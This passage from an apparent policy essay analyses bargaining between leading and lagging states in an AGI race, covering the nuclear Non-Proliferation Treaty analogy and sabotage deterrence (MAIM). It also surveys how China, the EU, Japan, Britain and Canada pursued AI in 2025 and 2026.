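In the bottom row, the laggard would take the deal, but the leader won't offer it. The laggard keeps racing because it has no offer and its research is worth the expense. An observer who sees a hopeless state still racing might wrongly assume that it turned down a safe share in favor of a long shot.

Higher stakes can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts a deal at any gap between it and the leader, but the leader always refuses because it no longer fears a race enough to share. The exact gaps mean little for real governments, which can't count discoveries that precisely.

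Some deals survive even if one side can hide its cheating. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, though an accident would expose it. The laggard still prefers to comply if the breakthrough is probably many periods away, or if accidents are likely or damaging enough. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. A run of bad luck could then end the deal, because the laggard can't tell a leader with nothing left to share from one that is cheating.

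### The bargain over nuclear weapons

Stafford and Trager take the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their main case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and in June 1968 the United Nations General Assembly approved a version that also promised "the fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have had the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

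Dane Swango disputes that this was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up the bomb, and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise was still essential to winning over the states without weapons. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that most major suppliers began to require membership in nonproliferation agreements after India's nuclear test in 1974.

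The states that refused or left the bargain are a harder test for the model. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India and Israel fit the model fairly well, because both were close to a bomb in the 1960s and a lagging state has less reason to settle when it is close to catching up.

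Pakistan and North Korea fit the model less well. Both were further from a bomb in the 1960s, which implies they should have been readier to settle for civilian technology. But each feared a stronger enemy, and power stations would not have protected them. They resemble the state below a survival threshold, for which a slightly larger share makes no difference. West Germany and Japan could probably have built bombs too, but they joined the treaty under American military protection. A joint AI project, too, might need to offer security as well as income.

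Promises of security can fail as well. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Any government that considers trading its AI program for protection is likely to know this.

Sharing can also help a state build what it promised to give up. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Several studies cited by Stafford and Trager found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons program. States that already wanted a bomb may have sought more help and avoided the treaty, so these findings don't prove that either the help or the treaty changed what states did.

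The nuclear powers already had the bomb when they made their offer, but they still had reason to keep other states content, because those states could build bombs later. If AGI let its owner prevent anyone else from building it, a laggard that had given up its AI program could no longer threaten to build its own.

### The power to sabotage

A state that can't build AGI may still be able to stop a rival from building it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that major powers won't stand by while a rival builds AI far beyond human ability, since they would be in danger whether the rival controlled it or lost control. They could corrupt the rival's training runs, attack the power or cooling systems of its data centers, or ultimately bomb the data centers. Burying the data centers to protect them would take years longer and push the total cost into the hundreds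 of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They hope it would lead states to accept inspections and eventually to develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with negotiated sharing of the benefits.

The threat of sabotage could raise a laggard's share even if it had no chance of winning. Suppose both states value sole control of AGI at 1, a world without AGI at 0.2, and a rival's sole control at 0. The laggard has a 50% chance of stopping the leader, and retaliation for trying would reduce its payoff by 0.04. Sabotage is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.06 to the laggard, so it needs a share of at least 6% to hold back, twice what a 3% chance of winning alone would justify. If the laggard attacks, the leader can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it would give up as much as 40% to prevent the attack. The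 final share could fall anywhere between 6% and 40%, depending on how well each side bargains.

Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing. Mueller writes that such a state might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen, since its own AI program is worth less than the leader's. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that a rival is less likely to attack if it believes it can still win the race. Sabotage would therefore appeal most to states without a promising solo program. But only a few states have the cyber or military forces to credibly threaten it. A small lagging state might be offered less in a joint project because the leader has to offer more to a more dangerous one.

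Critics doubt that such threats would work reliably. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligent AI, says MAIM assumes that rivals can identify a dangerous level of progress and stop a project that reaches it before it is too late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, but MAIM does not. A nuclear power that survives an attack can strike back, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the loser of an AGI race could not, because the winner would dominate it completely.

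Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the threat deters only people who already believe it, and there may always be someone important who hasn't heard it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. Even if they are right, a threat that prevents a race would not necessarily win the laggard a fair share.

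The leverage may also be temporary. A leader could promise 20% while its data centers were vulnerable, then withdraw the offer once AGI had made them safe. Forethought proposes shutdown switches for founding members, and Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest such switches. They could make the leverage last if they still worked after AGI arrived. Mueller considers reassuring rivals by deliberately staying vulnerable, but warns that this would be hard to arrange in the United States, where many private companies own the infrastructure and much of it is redundant.

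A broken promise might do less harm to a state with nuclear weapons. Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a state whose nuclear forces are well protected. If so, China could lose its promised share and still keep its independence, while a laggard without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally would risk much more by joining.

### Hidden progress and an agreed pace

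Members of a joint project also need to be convinced that nobody is secretly racing. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine the temptation to do so. Two equally advanced companies agree to develop AI only as fast as safety research allows, but neither can see the other's progress until the other deploys a model. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. The rival may then start racing too, but it can't erase the lead.

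The amount of secrecy the agreement can survive depends on the danger. Suppose safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and a year at top speed raises a company's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Suppose also that both companies discount future profits by 30% a year. With these invented numbers, the model gives the following limits on secrecy.

| Yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay in detection that the agreement can survive |
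|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | About 5 months |
| 7.5% | About 2.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Greater danger makes cheating less tempting because a disaster would end the cheater's profits too. A government that thought AI was fairly safe would have more reason to cheat and would need closer monitoring. Even fast detection doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each company still does best to race if it expects the other to race no matter what.

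The companies in the model start in equal positions. In a joint project, a lagging member could secretly continue its own program in the hope of catching up. The leader could also hide a breakthrough until it no longer needed the other members, which would be the more serious danger for a lagging member that had honestly closed its program.

Experts disagree about whether governments could detect this kind of cheating. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and think states would hold back if they could verify that others were doing the same. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are nearly indistinguishable and that inspections could expose military and industrial secrets. Both views could be right if an enormous training run is easy to detect but its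 purpose is hard to determine. Verification would then become harder if AGI needed less computing power than expected.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to report on models before deployment, and a joint project could give its lagging members inspectors of their own. If the inspectors' reports raised a laggard's confidence in the leader's promise from one half to three-quarters, its minimum share would fall from 6% to 4%. But inspectors could only warn that the leader was about to break its promise, and the warning would help a laggard only if it could still respond.

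## What are the states behind in AI doing now?

No state behind in AI appears to be gambling for resurrection in 2026. China is following the leading American companies, some months behind. Most other governments are buying access to foreign models while building some of their own computing capacity. But as far as the public record shows, nobody has offered any of them a guaranteed share in a joint AGI project, so none has had to choose between accepting a share and gambling on an unlikely win.

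Their policies in 2025 and 2026 fall into four responses, which many governments combine:

- **Solo bid:** trying to match or beat the leader's best models alone.
- **Coalition:** pooling money, chips, data or purchasing power with other states.
- **Hedge:** building national computing capacity while keeping access to other countries' models.
- **Cheap pursuit:** copying what the leader has shown to work and concentrating on putting it to use.

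### What would count as a gamble?

Governments use the label "sovereign AI" for very different things, including attempts to build competitive models, insurance against losing access to American ones, and ordinary subsidies for local companies. An observer should class a program as a gamble only if the government staked enough that failure would hurt and refused a safer option, such as buying access. The government should also have gone ahead although its own advisers thought success unlikely, or without wanting to hear their estimate.

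In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview from June 2026, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates that a group of American allies would need about $500 billion over four years and 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to build a frontier model. Every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

Leicht has in mind the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, which together produce over $30 trillion a year. The project would cost them roughly 0.4% of that annually. If Britain acted alone, it would have to spend about 3% of its output, more than it spends on defense. Leicht doubts that any treasury would agree to pay even a share of the cost, because the model would have no obvious buyers and the United States could hinder the project by withholding chips and coding tools.

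### China, some months behind

China is the only lagging state for which a solo bid looks realistic. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a count of 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. American private investment in AI that year was about $286 billion, more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state-directed money.

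A lack of computing power is a serious weakness for the states that are behind. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). That leaves about 30% for China, smaller American companies and everyone else.

China's official policy stresses putting AI to use across the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. These are only targets, and local officials have reason to report success whether or not the AI is useful. Robot installations are firmer evidence of adoption. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and its current five-year plan puts AI-powered robotics at the center of industrial strategy. Brookings' *China is running multiple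 AI races* attributes the focus on goals other than the frontier partly to constraints on the industry, so that focus doesn't prove that Chinese leaders are uninterested in AGI.

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. In the summer of 2026, one of these models, Kimi K3, caused enough concern in the United States that Kyle Chan devoted a podcast episode to it, *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*. In June, Leicht estimated that the closest followers were about four months behind the frontier.

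Progress on chips has been slower. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training in 2025 after failed runs on chips from Huawei, another Chinese company. It used Huawei's chips mainly to run finished models, which is easier than training a frontier model, so it was only partly independent of Nvidia.

China also pays for less conventional research. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a state-driven plan that supports brain-inspired and other routes to AGI alongside the language models that dominate American investment. For example, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has public backing, and its director, Song-Chun Zhu, doubts that language models alone will lead to AGI. If he is right, China could overtake companies that have invested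 almost entirely in language models.

### Is China gambling?

The case that China is pursuing the leader at low risk rests mainly on how quickly AI knowledge spreads. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite OpenAI's o1, the company's first model to improve its answers by reasoning at length before replying. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but its release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach was effective. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Because OpenAI had already spent the money to find out whether the idea would work, DeepSeek could invest with much less uncertainty.

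Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has documented campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation resembles the Soviet decision to copy IBM, except that the lag is a few months instead of several years and Chinese laboratories add important ideas of their own.

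Chips are the best evidence for the other reading. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because they depend on factories and on skills that engineers can't learn from a published paper. China is trying to catch up in that kind of industry. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that Chinese regulators had told major companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. If domestic chips stay behind, China will have given up computing power it could have bought.

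But relying on foreign chips was risky. Earlier in 2025, Washington had required a license to sell one of Nvidia's chips to China and then reversed itself, and it could change the rules again. Accepting somewhat worse chips now to avoid a sudden cutoff later looks more like insurance than a long shot. The unconventional research is closer to a long shot, but a government can fund many unlikely projects without gambling if each project is small and the main program continues.

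The available evidence suggests that low-risk pursuit describes China better than gambling for resurrection does. No public estimate shows Chinese officials accepting poor odds on AGI, and China's visible spending would still leave it with factories, robots and useful models if AGI never came. Some doubt remains because the investment figures omit a large amount of state money, which could include funding for a secret program.

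Following the leader may also get harder. Leicht expects the four-month lag to grow as American companies restrict access to their best models and use those models to build the next ones. Arbel and Tokson think AI that improves itself would produce a lasting lead only if the returns were exponential, which they doubt. If Leicht is right, China could lose the ability to follow cheaply just as coming first seemed more valuable, which would strengthen the case for a gamble.

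Official statements need careful reading. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run China Daily criticized American views of AI as a winner-take-all contest. That criticism fits the low-risk reading, but the newspaper is written for foreign audiences and had an obvious reason to attack the export controls.

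Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that much of the wider Chinese technology and policy community was skeptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. Some influential policy experts told them they were increasingly worried about the risks and interested in slowing down as one response. Amodei's essay proposed to preserve America's lead and offered China no share in AGI, so the hostile official reaction to it was not a refusal to share.

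### Four futures for the middle powers

The other states behind in AI are mostly middle powers, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, which are rich and technically capable but cannot match the United States or China. The Carnegie Endowment's study of their options, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy, starts from uncertainty about how fast the frontier moves and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

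The study's four scenarios combine fast or slow progress with a large or small gap: "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage". Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large gap. In it, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, and Washington has the means and the motive to restrict access. A middle power's best protection may be to supply something the American AI industry needs.

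Lagging states would also be most tempted to take a long shot in this future, because a cheap substitute would be much worse than the leader's system. If the gap were small, a state could download a nearly equivalent model and would have little reason to risk a large sum on building its own.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to look for such chokepoints in the supply chain, because this leverage is valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the dangerous ones. Where the right choice is unclear, governments should keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the worst outcomes. But the researchers also warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors and China's in electric vehicles as big bets that paid off. Both examples are successes picked in hindsight, so they don't show how often such bets fail.

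Advisers disagree about how openly these states should use their leverage. Leicht thinks that allies building their own frontier model would have to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips to stop Washington from blocking the project. The Brookings study warns against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation the allies want to avoid. Forethought suggests that middle powers help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to frontier AI, but thinks it would be hard to ensure that they get that access.

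### How safe is buying access?

Many advisers think middle powers should leave frontier AI development to others. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries can compete, and perhaps lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues for importing American systems. As long as the exporter keeps selling, countries that follow this advice get much of the benefit of AI without paying for enormous training runs.

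In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and Fable, a more limited public version of Mythos. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Because the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. The government also temporarily restricted the release of a new OpenAI model.

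Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches: specializing in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, and hedging. It treats aligning with a superpower as a bet on continued access, which is a fair description after June. Leicht goes further and treats every strategy except building a frontier model as a bet on American restraint, on models becoming cheap and interchangeable, or on followers keeping up.

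If they are right, buying access is also risky. The resulting dependence will probably turn out fairly well but has a small chance of going very badly, whereas a solo program for AGI will probably fail but has a small chance of an enormous gain. A government that fears dependence could therefore choose to build some capacity of its own out of caution.

### What governments have paid for

The European Union has announced much more AI investment than it has budgeted. InvestAI, launched in February 2025, aimed to mobilize €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centers. When the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them in July 2026, it offered up to €10 billion in EU and national money and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Even the full €30 billion would be small compared with the more than $700 billion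 that five American companies expect to invest in 2026, much of it in AI. The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028.

Japan is concentrating on robots and industry. Its Noetra initiative, with investment from 44 companies and organizations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. That is roughly 1% of the number Leicht thinks a frontier model would require, although each Rubin chip is more powerful than the ones he had in mind. Noetra hopes to have a general model around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. South Korea comes closer to a national attempt at general-purpose models. Several competing groups of companies receive public support there, but the country's models don't match the best American and Chinese ones.

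Britain has spread its money across many projects. In April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, set out a package of policies that included a £500 million sovereign AI initiative, though much of the package was not new, according to StateUp's *Why National AI Capability Is a Coordination Challenge* (2026). ARIA, a public agency for high-risk research, and the initiative's investment fund have backed companies such as the chip designers Fractile and OLIX, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees as a possible source of leverage over the United States. Most of these companies may fail, but backing many of them is much less risky for Britain than running one giant program.

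The government has also created an AI taskforce modelled on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* urges it to make sure that Washington and the leading companies have an interest in keeping Britain supplied, and that the country could cope if they cut it off.

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI computing. Canada has since signed a declaration of intent with Germany, which is a promise to cooperate and doesn't itself fund a model or a data center. It has also joined Germany in a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good?* discusses as part of Canada's effort to lead a middle-power alternative.

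| | Stated aim | Public money or planned hardware | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI throughout the economy | Full state spending unknown | Cheap pursuit, with small side bets |
| European Union | €200 billion of investment | Up to €10 billion for gigafactories | Hedge |
| Japan | Models for robots and industry | About 27,500 Nvidia chips, with private investors | Hedge and specialization |
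| Britain | Leverage and secure access | £500 million initiative | Hedge |
| Canada | A middle-power alternative | C$2 billion for computing | Hedge, with early steps toward a coalition |

None of the middle powers' programs meets the tests for a gamble. The amounts at stake are small compared with the countries' budgets, the programs would be useful without AGI, and the governments still buy American technology. The small sums also make a solo bid for AGI implausible, despite what ministers say about sovereignty.

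### Coalitions without a share in AGI

A Brookings study proposes that the middle powers pool more of this effort under "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and data centers, while each kept control of how it uses AI. They would focus on industrial AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and other systems where a trusted supplier matters more than a low price.

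The cost would be several hundred billion dollars over several years, while Brookings thinks the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. It hopes public purchasing could make up some of the difference, since EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on it. If they committed part of that to the coalition's products, companies could borrow against the promised orders. Airbus began with binding orders and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft. By contrast, Gaia-X, a European cloud computing project, had many members but little capital and no product, and it never produced a rival to the American companies.

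Under the Brookings plan, members that contributed money, technology, data or orders would receive matching rights to the results. They could keep their national programs and their partnerships with American or Chinese companies. Members would therefore give up much less of their outside option than they would by joining Forethought's project, which would ban frontier training elsewhere. But while the coalition would help members keep some independence in industrial AI, it would give them no claim on anyone's AGI.

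Several weaker coalitions already exist. Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both and is attracting investment from both sides, though Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes its position as "very precarious".

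Hedging between the blocs may become harder. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter that would tell countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It isn't clear whether anyone sent the letter. Brookings worries that the wording could also cover an independent effort by middle powers. If so, the United States would be asking countries for some of the exclusivity of a joint AGI project without offering them a share of the results.

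In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman is skeptical of the project because smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) examines whether Britain could bring middle powers together. In April Kendall promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security but insisted, according to Reuters, that this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

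Britain's most ambitious proposal is the Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The compact is still a proposal for common rules and doesn't include a joint development program.

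### Has any state turned down a share?

No government appears to have publicly offered another a guaranteed share in a joint AGI project. Pax Silica concerns supply chains, and Washington could withdraw the model access that the 15 partner countries received. The United States and China are setting up a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents (discussed in Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*), but neither arrangement would give China part of an American AGI program. The more generous arrangements, such as Forethought's, are only proposals.

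We therefore can't infer from current behavior whether a lagging state would accept or refuse a share. The middle powers aren't making solo bids, but that may be because they can't afford a serious attempt or because they doubt that AGI is close. A real offer would probably come only once the leader was convinced that AGI was close.
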